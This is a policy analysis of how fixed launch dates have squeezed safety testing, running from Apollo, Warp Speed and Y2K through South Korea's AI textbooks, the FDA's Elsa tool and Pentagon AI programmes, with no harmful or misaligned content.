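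NASA first expected the redesign to delay crewed flights by about a year, but the work proved much larger. The first crew flew in October 1968, about 20 months later than planned. Had NASA publicly promised a landing in 1967, it could not have paused crewed flights for that long and kept its promise. It landed two men on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before its public deadline.

The delay set Apollo back less than it seems, because other parts of the programme were late as well as the spacecraft. While crews were grounded, engineers caught up on the lunar module, the Saturn V rocket, the computers and the simulators, and NASA flew the rocket without a crew. The estimated cost of Apollo rose by $472 million, or about 2%, largely because of the longer launch schedule.

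In terms of Austin's model, politicians also lowered the penalty for admitting a delay. The committee called the target date essential to managing the programme but put safety first, "even at the expense of target dates". Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that a landing in the 1970s would be no disaster if the delay made it safer.

NASA dropped one planned test flight of the Saturn V. In November 1967 it had announced three flights without a crew. The second, in April 1968, suffered severe vibration and engine failures. Schedule pressure had clearly returned by August, when the programme director, Samuel Phillips, restricted hardware changes to mandatory ones because key objectives were in jeopardy, according to Apollo Explorer. The lunar module was late, and American officials feared that the Soviet Union would get a crew to the Moon first. NASA replaced the third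 uncrewed flight with ground tests and analysis of the faults, which may have been a sound decision but was also a gamble. It put astronauts on that rocket and sent them around the Moon in December.

NASA took more care over crew safety after the Apollo 1 fire than before it, although it had less time left to meet its deadline, so the date alone can't explain the carelessness of 1966. The cause of the improvement is harder to identify, because NASA changed its rules, managers and spacecraft at once, and three deaths had made everyone pay attention.

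### A vaccine before the election

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 with a promise of first doses by January 2021. The Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19* (2020) reports that developing a vaccine typically takes ten years or longer. The programme saved most of that time by carrying out key steps at the same time.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies. Manufacturers also began large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and the government had agreed to bear much of the loss if a vaccine failed. It also backed vaccines that worked in different ways, so that one scientific failure would not affect them all. None of this required smaller trials. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people in its main trial and Moderna about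 30,000.

The programme shortened the wait between the last injection and public use. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up before it licenses a vaccine. For an emergency authorisation, which allows people to use an unlicensed product during a crisis, it asked that at least half of the participants be followed for at least two months after the final dose.

Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the agency's senior vaccine reviewers, explained the choice in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They wrote that harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months would give doctors time to notice and assess them. Two months was also the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last. They acknowledged a case for waiting longer, because some of the vaccines used new technology, and the World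 Health Organization had proposed three months of effectiveness data. The FDA therefore postponed part of its usual check until after launch, but it did so openly, under a separate legal procedure, and expected the trials to continue.

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November, and the two-month rule made that very unlikely. The FDA sent its draft guidance to the White House in September. Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, and other officials had objected to the 60-day period. Hahn refused to change the rule, arguing that the press would report any change and people would trust the vaccine less.

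On 6 October the FDA published its advice to manufacturers, including the two-month rule, in papers for a public meeting of outside advisers. Hahn informed the White House but did not ask for permission. Meadows called later that day to say the formal guidance had been approved.

The panel's Democratic majority had a political interest in this account, and *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (GBH, 2020) reports two administration officials as saying that nobody had blocked the guidance, which had simply gone through review. But the president had publicly said that the White House might not approve it, and after its release he called the rules "just another political hit job" in a tweet (Perrone and Freking, *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment*). The rule was also slightly flexible. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine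 centre, said that a median of seven weeks would be acceptable (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*).

The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, too late for the election but in time for the programme's original date. The government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year, but fewer than three million had received a dose by then.

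The trials could not have found every danger, however carefully the FDA protected them. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has only about an 18% chance of including even one case. Following the same people for six months would not help much if the harm appears within weeks. Doctors discovered rare heart inflammation and blood clots in 2021, after millions had received the vaccines. Monitoring after launch was needed to detect such rare harms, as it is for any AI system whose rare faults appear only when very many people use it.

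### The computer date that nobody could move

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 1 January 2000 as a day in 1900. No government could postpone the date. The US government told its agencies to repair, test and reinstall their most important systems by March 1999, nine months early, and spent more than $8 billion on the problem. Agencies worked on those systems first and planned how to operate without any that failed.

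This deadline gave officials a reason to test because its arrival could expose any remaining faults, whereas most launch dates do not reveal that testing was reduced. An official who skipped the tests risked a very public failure in the first week of January and had no launch to earn praise in the meantime.

There were few serious failures, but Italy and South Korea, which had started late and spent much less, also had little trouble. Sceptics concluded that much of the American work had been unnecessary. But the other countries may have depended less on old software, or benefited from repairs that American suppliers had already made. The date clearly led to a great deal of testing, but it is uncertain whether this was the right amount.

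Some faults survived, including one that nobody noticed in January. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff took months to find the error because the results looked plausible. Faults in AI systems also often produce plausible results, and a fixed date exposes such faults less reliably than it exposes crashes.

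### Dated targets for safety itself

A government can also set officials a safety target and a deadline. In February 2004, China's work safety agency gave every province "death ceilings", annual limits on accidental deaths, with separate limits for categories such as coal mining, roads and fires. The agency aimed to reduce deaths by 2.5% in the first year. The *People's Daily* printed each province's deaths beside its ceilings, and officials who exceeded the ceilings damaged their chances of promotion.

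*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) reports that recorded deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. In every category, far fewer provinces finished the year just above their ceiling than just below it. Accidents depend partly on luck, so the two numbers should have been similar. Nine months into the year, the gap was visible only in coal mining, so in the other categories it emerged in the last quarter.

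Officials had ways to adjust the numbers. A death counted as a road death only if the victim died within seven days, which gave officials a reason to keep badly injured people alive until the eighth day. In 2005, China also recorded almost the same workplace death rate as the United States, which is hard to believe because China was much poorer and its mines were far more dangerous.

From 2005, some provinces also refused to promote local officials who exceeded their own ceilings. Fisman and Wang estimate that this cut the chance of exceeding a provincial ceiling by about ten percentage points, from 19%, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Provinces that stayed within their ceilings did so by about the same margin with or without the rule, as one would expect if officials cared mainly about not exceeding them.

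A break at the ceiling is consistent with real improvements in safety. An official close to the limit in November could order mines to stop work until January, which would prevent deaths and protect the official's career. Fisman and Wang say they can't rule out real improvement, and they had no reliable data on output or safety spending to check for it.

Coal mining very likely did become safer. Official figures show coal mine deaths falling from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to under 1,400 in 2012, while output rose to about two and a half times its 2002 level. If mining had remained as dangerous per tonne, more than 17,000 miners would have died in 2012, and officials would have had to hide over nine in ten of those deaths. Officials did hide some deaths throughout the period, but concealment on that scale is implausible. Fisman and Wang also found a smaller break at the ceiling for accidents that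 killed three or more people, which are harder to hide.

But the ceilings may not explain the fall in deaths. Coal deaths had begun to fall before 2004, and the government was closing thousands of small, dangerous mines while larger ones brought in machinery. The closures would have saved lives under any system of targets.

### When one accident ends a career

In 2018, China toughened its penalty for major workplace accidents, those that kill at least three people, by disqualifying the responsible local officials from promotion. *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*, from Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, summarises a 2025 working paper on the effects by Yi Chen, Qiang He, Jiaqi Liu and Li-An Zhou. Major accidents fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022.

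The evidence for the centre's claim that the rule caused this fall is weak. Chen and colleagues measured how officials in 276 cities behaved in the 28 days before and after an accident, which can't show how many accidents the rule prevented. Pandemic restrictions had also closed many workplaces by 2022, which may explain some of the fall. Officials also have a strong reason to underreport deaths, because a third death ends their careers under the rule.

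The findings about behaviour are better supported. Before the reform, officials tried to make up for an accident by doing well in other areas. New company registrations rose by about 10% in the following weeks and environmental penalties by about 3%. Younger mayors, who had more to gain from promotion, reacted most. After the reform, these increases disappeared.

Officials stopped making an extra effort after an accident, but registrations and penalties did not fall significantly below their usual level. Stanford SCCEI overstates this finding by describing it as officials "lying flat", a Chinese expression for giving up. Some of the lost effort was also of doubtful value, because companies registered in the rush had less capital than usual.

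A ministry could repeat both mistakes with AI. If it sets a maximum number of serious AI faults and lets the office that runs the system count them, the office has a reason to classify faults as something else. If a single fault ends a career, an official who has had one gains little by working harder to prevent another, and an official who discovers a fault early has strong reason not to report it.

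### Money, scope and the power to refuse

People remember Apollo and Warp Speed because they succeeded, so a feature they share may not explain their success. Features shared by disasters can mislead in the same way. The evidence that a feature helped is stronger if programmes without it did worse.

Apollo, Warp Speed and the American repair of old computers all had enough money to do several things at once. In 2002, NASA had a fixed date and a tight budget, and it tried to save time on inspections and tests. But money alone did not keep Apollo safe, since NASA's budget peaked the year before the fire. Money also can't speed up every test. A vaccine maker can recruit more volunteers, but it still needs two months to observe two months of side effects. Similarly, a school needs a year to measure how an AI tutor affects pupils over a year.

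Programmes can also reduce what they deliver. Warp Speed delivered far fewer doses than promised, and agencies preparing for 2000 left less important computers until later. NASA could not reduce Apollo's goal, but it froze the spacecraft's design and kept work on later missions from distracting the contractor. Node 2, by contrast, had to be complete on delivery. Dropping features can create risks too. HealthCare.gov's managers postponed a tool for browsing insurance plans without an account, which sent more visitors into the overloaded registration system.

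The FDA's own record shows most clearly the value of a reviewer who can refuse. Six weeks before it published the vaccine rule, and under the same commissioner, the agency authorised convalescent plasma, which is blood plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence was too weak. The president accused the FDA of stalling, and it issued the authorisation on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, Hahn overstated the benefits at a White House press conference and later apologised.

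The FDA had the same legal powers over plasma and vaccines, and the president could dismiss its commissioner in either case. The stakes differed, because plasma went to sick patients and a vaccine would go to millions of healthy people. But the vaccine reviewers also had a specific two-month requirement, which newspapers had reported before any company had results to submit. The White House could not shorten it without the public noticing. For plasma, officials could argue about whether the evidence was good enough, and few outsiders could tell whether the standard had changed.

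A ministry could easily copy the vaccine rule by publishing, before testing begins, the results an AI system must achieve. Lowering the pass mark later would then be almost as visible as missing the launch date.

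## Audits and staff accounts of AI launched to a date by civil ministries

In January 2023, before any publisher had built an AI textbook, South Korea's education ministry announced that schools would start using them in 2025. The textbooks were browser-based programs meant to assess what each pupil understood, recommend suitable exercises and show the teacher how the class was doing. The first ones covered maths, English and, for older pupils, computing.

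The ministry had listed the checks it planned to make before the launch, and the state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, later examined what it had done.

### Six months of checks in three

The education ministry's *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* (2023), its plan for AI digital textbooks, gave publishers until May 2024 to develop the textbooks and reviewers until August 2024 to approve them. Teachers would then spend about six months, from September to February, checking that the programs were stable and usable for lesson planning. The ministry had run a longer trial between 2014 and 2017, when it tested an earlier generation of digital textbooks in 296 schools before offering them more widely.

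The work fell behind almost immediately. Asia Economy's *Board of Audit and Inspection* summarises the findings that the auditors published on 17 December 2025. On 31 August 2023, the ministry invited publishers to develop textbooks, but it did not supply key technical standards until December. Publishers had started without them and had to redesign their systems, which the auditors thought was likely to cause delays and lower quality.

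Asia Economy's *Can It Be Used Next Year?* reports that publishers were only starting to apply in August 2024, when the ministry had planned to finish approving the textbooks. Asia Economy's *AI Digital Textbooks Excluded from Korean Language and Technology & Home Economics* reports that the ministry announced the results on 29 November, with 76 textbooks from 12 applicants passing. The ministry kept the March launch, so teachers had three months for checks that were supposed to take six. The imaginary ministry with the 24-month project lost the same amount of testing time.

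Hong (2026), in *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds heads*, reports that the auditors found the teachers' checks insufficient. The ministry also shortened a trial run in which teachers were to confirm that the textbooks worked and suggest improvements. Asia Economy's *[Exclusive] AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times* uses official letters to trace the date changes and attributes them to delays in choosing textbooks and agreeing on fees.

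| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for publishers | August 2023 | December 2023 |
| Approval of the textbooks | August 2024 | November 2024 |
| Time between approval and launch | About six months | About three months |
| Trial run | 22 January to 21 February 2025 | 17 to 28 February 2025 |
| Launch | March 2025 | March 2025 |

Only the launch happened on the ministry's schedule. The trial run shrank from 31 days to 12 and ended just before the school year began, so publishers had almost no time to fix any problems teachers found.

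Kang Kyung-sook, a legislator who opposed the programme, put the complaint to the minister in January 2025. According to Rest of World, she said print textbooks take 18 months to develop, nine to review and six to prepare for schools, while the AI textbooks had taken 12, three and three. Her figures for the AI textbooks fit the dates above. Her figures for print seem to be for a normal timetable, which that year's print textbooks could not have followed either, because it takes 33 months and the ministry settled the new curriculum only in December 2022, about 27 months before it took effect. The AI textbooks still had much less time, although they were the less familiar product.

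### How much of this was due to the date

The shortened trial run counts as cutting a corner, because the ministry had planned a month for it and allowed less than two weeks. The teachers' review probably counts too. The auditors also criticised the ministry for launching without a pilot, but that is harder to classify because the 2023 plan promised a review by teachers, not a full classroom trial. The auditors have since asked the ministry to pilot any new type of textbook.

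The ministry announced the date long before it shortened either check, and the two are fairly clearly linked. Each earlier step ran late, the school year could not move, and the checks came last. Asia Economy's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal* reports that Lee Ju-ho, the education minister, told legislators in October 2024 that the 2025 launch could not change because approval would be complete by the end of November. He was more flexible about later years. In November the ministry dropped Korean language and home economics, which were due in 2026, and delayed social studies and science by a year. The regional education chiefs had asked it to keep the 2025 launch and reconsider what came after.

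Enthusiasm is a serious alternative explanation to the deadline. Lee also told the legislators that the effectiveness of digital textbooks in these subjects had been widely verified around the world, and a minister who believes that has little reason to order a pilot, with or without a deadline. Poor management explains the late technical standards at least as well as the deadline does, because a ministry in a hurry had every reason to supply them early.

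Commercial pressure mattered mainly once the launch was close. In October 2023, the ministry told publishers that every school would have to adopt the textbooks, and they invested on that basis. By January 2025, they had spent around 3 billion won (about $2 million) on each subject, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Education Postpones Full Introduction of AI Textbooks by One Year*. A company that has hired staff for a March launch loses money if the ministry takes another year to test the product.

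### What schools piloted in 2024

Some accounts contradict the auditors. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* (2025) describes a pilot of the AI textbooks in spring 2024. This is almost certainly a mistake, because publishers did not submit their textbooks for approval until that August. The year groups and subjects it lists match the March 2025 launch, so the article may have the wrong year.

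Schools did try other AI software. The education ministry's *디지털 기반 교육혁신 방안* (2023), a wider plan for digital education, called for 300 schools in 2023 and 700 in 2024 to use private companies' courseware, programs that assess a pupil's level and supply lessons to match. Asia Economy's *Operating 300 Digital Leading Schools... Classes with AI Programs* confirms that these trials were to begin in the second half of 2023, ahead of the textbooks. Asia Economy's *First Physical Reveal of AI Digital Textbook... Developers Focus on Customized Learning* reports that an official mentioned 1,046 pilot schools when the ministry first showed the finished textbooks, but the official was probably also talking about courseware.

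The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* reports that selected schools tried textbook prototypes. If so, "no pilot" is slightly too strong, but a prototype can't show whether the approved version will keep working when a whole class logs in. In Choi (2025), *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, "piloted" refers instead to the first term of 2025, by which time about a third of the country's schools had adopted the textbooks.

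The auditors' finding therefore holds for the textbooks that pupils used. The ministry did find that, among 1,049 pupils using the courseware, the average score for using learning strategies rose from 3.55 to 3.86, and the score for self-regulation rose from 3.59 to 3.71. However, pupils may improve on such measures as they get older, and the courseware was different software from the textbooks that the ministry was about to launch.

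### Pupils who never logged in

In January 2025, two months before the launch, the ministry dropped its plan to make the textbooks compulsory and let each school decide for a year whether to use them. The ministry kept the launch date but had less to deliver by then. The first year also became something like the pilot the programme had lacked, although publishers had already built the product and the government had paid for much of the equipment.

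The auditors checked how often pupils used the textbooks between March and May at the schools that had opted in. On average, 8.1% used them on more than ten days and 60% never logged in. Among first-year high school pupils, 72.8% never opened the English textbook. The auditors also surveyed 513 teachers of English and maths, of whom 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that the textbooks were little more than a digital copy of the printed ones.

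The ministry had tested its older digital textbooks for four years, yet its 2023 plan shows that only 13.1% of primary pupils, 15.2% of middle school pupils and 8.7% of high school pupils opened them in 2022. The AI textbooks did quite well by that standard, since about 40% of pupils opened them at least once. The comparison is rough because the schools in the audit had chosen to take part, but it suggests that many pupils would have ignored the AI textbooks even after careful testing. A pilot would have helped mainly by letting the ministry discover this before it spent the money. Hong puts government spending on preparations from 2023 to 2025 at 1.41 trillion won, or roughly $900 million.

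Schools can adopt a technology that few pupils use, as happened in the city of Daegu. According to a legislator's figures reported in *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 ‘강제 논란’* (Jin, 2025), 98.9% of the city's schools adopted AI textbooks in the first term of 2025, against an average of 29.5% elsewhere. However, only 14.2% of pupils in the third year of primary school and 7% in the first year of high school logged in. The legislator suspected that officials had put pressure on schools. China's targets for AI penetration could also overstate use if officials count installations instead.

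In August 2025 the National Assembly removed the AI textbooks' legal status as textbooks and made them optional teaching material. Rest of World reports that the share of schools using them fell from 37% in the first term to 19% in the second. These changes reflect politics as well as testing. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had championed the textbooks, lost office after declaring martial law, and his successor had campaigned against them.

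Publishers say that politics destroyed a useful product. Kim Jong-hee of Dong-A Publishing told Rest of World that the textbooks helped struggling pupils, children with disabilities and those whose families spoke little Korean, and that schools needed more practice with them. Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025) reports a survey by the publishers and their trade association, in which more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful. Most teachers who found them useless had stopped using them, so a survey of active users was bound to be favourable. In June 2026 more than ten publishers sued the ministry for 200 billion won, so the next minister who wants to postpone an AI launch will know that suppliers may go to court.

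### Harm to quality or to safety

The Korean record shows harm to quality, public money and trust, but not that the missing checks made anyone unsafe. A pupil on Jeju Island told Rest of World that technical faults had delayed all his classes and that the lessons didn't match his level. A maths teacher thought the textbooks had clearly been rushed. Others complained of factual errors and risks to pupils' data. The publishers say they followed the country's security rules and stored no personal data, and neither the complaints nor the auditors' main findings describe a leak.

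This is only weak evidence that the textbooks were safe, because few pupils used them for long and any effect on how children learn would take more than one term to appear. If the ministry had kept use compulsory, far more children would have used software that had a 12-day trial run. Opposition from teachers, parents and legislators limited pupils' exposure, which the ministry's own checks should have done.

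The auditors' account also deserves some caution, because the opposition-controlled National Assembly requested the audit in February 2025 and the auditors published it after the opposition had won the presidency. But their most important findings rest on dated documents and login records, and the ministry's own plan confirms how far the schedule slipped.

### An assistant for drug reviewers

On 8 May 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, told every part of the agency to start introducing generative AI immediately and to finish by 30 June. The agency said it had just completed a pilot with scientific reviewers. On 2 June, four weeks early, it launched Elsa, a tool built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It said the project was under budget and that staff could use Elsa to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, write code and choose sites to inspect.

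The FDA's announcements gave outsiders almost nothing to judge Elsa by. The May announcement quoted an official who said AI had let him finish three days' work in minutes, but it included no error rate, description of the pilot's tasks or comparison with reviewers working unaided. The agency may have tested Elsa thoroughly in private, but it asked the public to take its word that the pilot had gone well, and it would never accept such an assurance from a company.

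In July 2025 CNN interviewed six current and former FDA officials about the agency's AI. Three said that its Elsa tool invented studies that did not exist or misrepresented real research. Staff had tested it with questions they could check, such as how many drugs of a certain type were approved for children, and it had given wrong answers. It also could not open many of the documents reviewers need, including companies' submissions. One employee said that anything staff lacked the time to double-check was unreliable.

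Makary replied that he had not heard those particular concerns and that nobody had to use Elsa. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models do. The health department said that CNN's sources were disgruntled and that some had never used the current version.

These accounts come from a few mostly anonymous people at an agency that had recently lost thousands of staff, so some of them may well have been bitter. But language models are known to invent references, and Walsh did not deny the problem. CNN did not link any drug decision to an invented study. As with the Korean textbooks, the evidence shows poor quality and a risk to safety that may never have led to harm.

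For some tasks, it is reasonable to defend the tool by saying that its use is voluntary. A reviewer who uses Elsa to tidy up an email can see whether the result is any good. But checking a summary of 300 pages properly means reading the 300 pages. Reviewers have the most reason to use the summary when a drug deadline is close, which is also when they have the least time to check it. Making the tool optional also moves the job of testing it from the agency to each employee, who has no easy way to learn what errors colleagues have found.

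The FDA kept developing Elsa and encouraging people to use it. In December 2025 it offered staff AI agents that could carry out multi-step work. Like Elsa, these were optional. The FDA also said that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa, which counters the complaint that nobody wanted it but does not measure how often it was wrong.

The 30 June deadline is hard to blame for any lack of testing, because the FDA launched Elsa four weeks early. Its leaders seem to have valued speed for its own sake, much as NASA's managers praised staff for every day they saved before the Node 2 launch. The deadline may still have made seven weeks seem a normal amount of time to introduce AI across a large regulator. The FDA did not publish a test plan, so outsiders cannot tell whether it shortened one. It can fairly be criticised for launching Elsa quickly with little public evidence to support it, but that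 does not prove that anyone cut corners.

### Dates for safety duties

Governments also set deadlines for testing AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave US agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safety practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, a written assessment of the system's likely effects, monitoring, and a way for people to appeal. Agencies were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

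The FDA launched Elsa ten months before that date. The rules might not have applied to it anyway, since the FDA can argue that reviewers, not Elsa, make the decisions.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct important work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions. These provisions are sensible, and publishing a waiver is much better than dropping a test without disclosing it. But agencies only had to document their compliance and be ready to report it, so it is harder for the public to check whether they met the April deadline than whether a chatbot has launched.

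The April 2026 deadline also replaced an earlier one. In March 2024 the previous administration had told agencies to adopt similar practices by 1 December 2024. The budget office could extend that deadline by up to a year for individual systems, and did so for many. The new administration withdrew the 2024 policy before those extensions ran out. An agency that had done nothing by December 2024 could therefore get 16 more months without formally missing a deadline.

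The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a welfare payment. Suppliers of these systems have to manage risks, test for accuracy and arrange for human oversight. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, and lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them.

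The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed their own deadlines for writing the technical standards, which explain in detail how a company can show that its system complies. The Korean publishers had the same problem in the autumn of 2023. South Korea's ministry kept its date and made the publishers redesign their systems, while the EU moved its date. The EU made the better decision on this point, since companies that guess at a standard may spend a lot of money on the wrong tests.

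However, postponing a safety duty has a different effect from postponing a launch. If South Korea had delayed its textbooks, pupils would have kept their printed ones while teachers finished the checks. While the EU waits for its standards, companies can keep selling hiring software that nobody has had to test under the new rules. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for duties that don't depend on detailed standards, such as keeping records and naming a responsible person.

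### Which dates slip

If governments put launches ahead of safety, deadlines for safety duties should slip more often than launch dates. The cases here fit that prediction only loosely.

| Date | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Korean AI textbooks, March 2025 | Launch | Met, but no longer compulsory |
| More Korean subjects, 2026 | Launch | Some dropped, others delayed a year |
| Elsa, June 2025 | Launch | Four weeks early |
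| US minimum practices, December 2024 | Safety duty | Often extended, then replaced by April 2026 |
| EU bans on certain uses of AI, February 2025 | Safety duty | Applied on time |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models, August 2025 | Safety duty | Applied on time |
| EU high-risk rules, August 2026 | Safety duty | Postponed by 16 months |

Two of the three launch dates held, as did two of the four safety dates. These are far too few cases to support a general rule, since one more postponed launch would make the two shares equal. The cases also differ in ways that matter more than whether the date was for a launch or for safety. A ban on a practice that few companies rely on is easier to bring in on time than a duty that requires thousands of companies to test their products. How far away the date is also seems to matter, since South Korea's ministry moved the launch date for the 2026 subjects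 fairly easily when it was more than a year away.

There is still reason to expect safety dates to be weaker than launch dates. Suppliers usually want to sell early and comply late, so their commercial interests help to keep launch dates fixed and delay safety dates. Korean publishers fought to keep the textbooks compulsory, and dozens of European companies asked the EU to pause its AI rules for two years. The people who would benefit from a test are harder to organise, since most of them don't yet know that an AI system will mark their work or read their job application.

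The clearest evidence comes from inside the Korean project, which launched on time even though the standards, the approvals and the trial run were all late. A ministry could prevent this by making the launch depend on the checks. If South Korea had announced that schools would get the textbooks at the start of the first term after a six-month review, the three-month delay in approval would have moved the launch to the autumn of 2025 without shortening the review.

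## Policy documents and test records of military AI programmes

Armed forces publish far less about their AI systems than civil ministries do. Most of the public evidence on American military AI consists of orders, auditors' findings and a few leaked or reported trial results. The target date for one American programme, a purchase of drones called Replicator, has already passed.

### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defence secretary, promised to supply the armed forces with thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to counter China's military build-up. A year later she said the programme was on track. By August 2025, when the 24 months ended, the forces had received hundreds. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* quotes T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase, as saying that "thousands more" were on contract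 when he left that summer.

Officials still described Replicator as a success. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides". That is defensible if the goal was to get drones into production faster than the Pentagon usually does, but the programme missed the date Hicks had promised by a wide margin. The change of administration made this less embarrassing, because Hegseth had not set the date.

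Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s findings on the causes of the delay. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. Some were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials chose them. The Pentagon also had trouble finding software that could command many different drones at once, which a swarm requires.

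American drones did badly in two trials in the summer of 2025. Off California, a software glitch made autonomous boats collide, and the Pentagon then paused the contract of L3Harris, the software supplier. In Alaska, prototypes failed to launch, missed their targets or crashed. Neither trial was necessarily part of Replicator, although L3Harris was also working on that programme.

Choosing an unfinished drone counts as cutting a corner only if the selection rules required a finished one, and outsiders have not seen those rules. The choice made a delay more likely because the 24 months had to cover design as well as production and testing.

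The trials are evidence that the Pentagon did not skip testing. Testers found faults, and the Defense Innovation Unit, the office in charge of Replicator, stopped work on a contract worth nearly $20 million because of one. An office that put its deadline above everything else would have ignored the collision. On the public evidence, Replicator's date mostly slipped, and the Pentagon delivered fewer systems rather than thousands of untested ones.

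The best evidence of weak testing concerns a single weapon, the Switchblade, an exploding drone bought under Replicator. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that limited initial testing left it unprepared for electronic jamming in Ukraine. But the United States began sending Switchblades to Ukraine in 2022, a year before Hicks announced Replicator, so her deadline probably can't explain the gaps in their first tests. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, suspects that Replicator's poor choice of aircraft was partly due to pressure to spend a growing budget, which would be a problem with or without a deadline.

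This conclusion is tentative because the Pentagon has been secretive. The Congressional Research Service reported that even members of Congress had difficulty getting information about Replicator. The Pentagon has not published a list of planned and completed tests, which would settle most of the question.

### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy on 9 January 2026 as a six-page memorandum from Hegseth. He set several new deadlines and allowed officials to remove requirements that might cause delays.

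Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects". They include AI agents that help to plan battles, a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, and GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. Each project's intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July. The deadline could have helped testing, because a demonstration shows soldiers a prototype while designers can still change it. It would do harm if commanders treated a good demonstration as a substitute for a test.

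The second deadline recurs with every new model. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployed "within 30 days of public release". In effect, this sets a deadline for reviewing each model. An office could still turn a model down, because Hegseth asked for an arrangement that "enables" such speed. But he also made speed of delivery a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

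At the detection rate in the example of the ministry's 24-month project, testers would miss about 74% of the faults even if they could spend all thirty days testing. Government access to some models before release could give testers a head start. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety assessment quoted in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, had already warned that proper testing usually takes much longer than the timescales in four earlier Pentagon contracts for advanced AI.

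According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), AI companies do not yet have mature ways to test their models for high-stakes military uses. More time for testing would therefore not solve every problem.

Hegseth also asked for monthly reports on how quickly each project deployed its systems and how long each round of improvement took. The AI office would rank a wider group of projects by "speed and impact". Future funding would depend mainly on how much people used a system and how it affected their missions. An unreliable system should eventually score badly for its effect on missions. But Hegseth asked for no count of errors or completed tests, so project leaders have an incentive to work on what their superiors can see, as Holmström and Milgrom describe. Only one benchmark of model quality had a deadline. It was due within 90 days and was for "objectivity", by which he meant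 freedom from ideological bias.

The best-known clause is less clear than critics suggest. Hegseth wrote that the department must "eliminate blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation" and other things. Literally, a blocker to testing is something that prevents tests, such as a shortage of test ranges. But his list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as one of the obstacles. He used similar wording, and said "we are blowing up these barriers", in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

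On either reading, testing rules became easier to set aside. Hegseth created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, run by the under secretary for research and engineering, that can waive any requirement not written into statute. As GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, the same under secretary has supervised the AI office, which is responsible for the safe use of AI, since August 2025. The under secretary also receives the monthly reports on speed. One official therefore has to deliver AI quickly, make sure it is safe and decide which rules to waive. Civilian agencies have to publish a summary when they waive a minimum practice for high-impact AI, but Hegseth did not require his board to publish summaries of its waivers.

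In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system behave as people intend. In that sense, he was accepting that some military AI would misbehave. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and elsewhere in the memorandum Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" to mean consistent with policy. He may have meant only that offices should stop waiting for one another. If he did mean the behaviour of AI, the comparison is far too general, because the harm can range from time wasted when a chatbot fills in travel forms wrongly to deaths when a targeting system attacks the wrong people.

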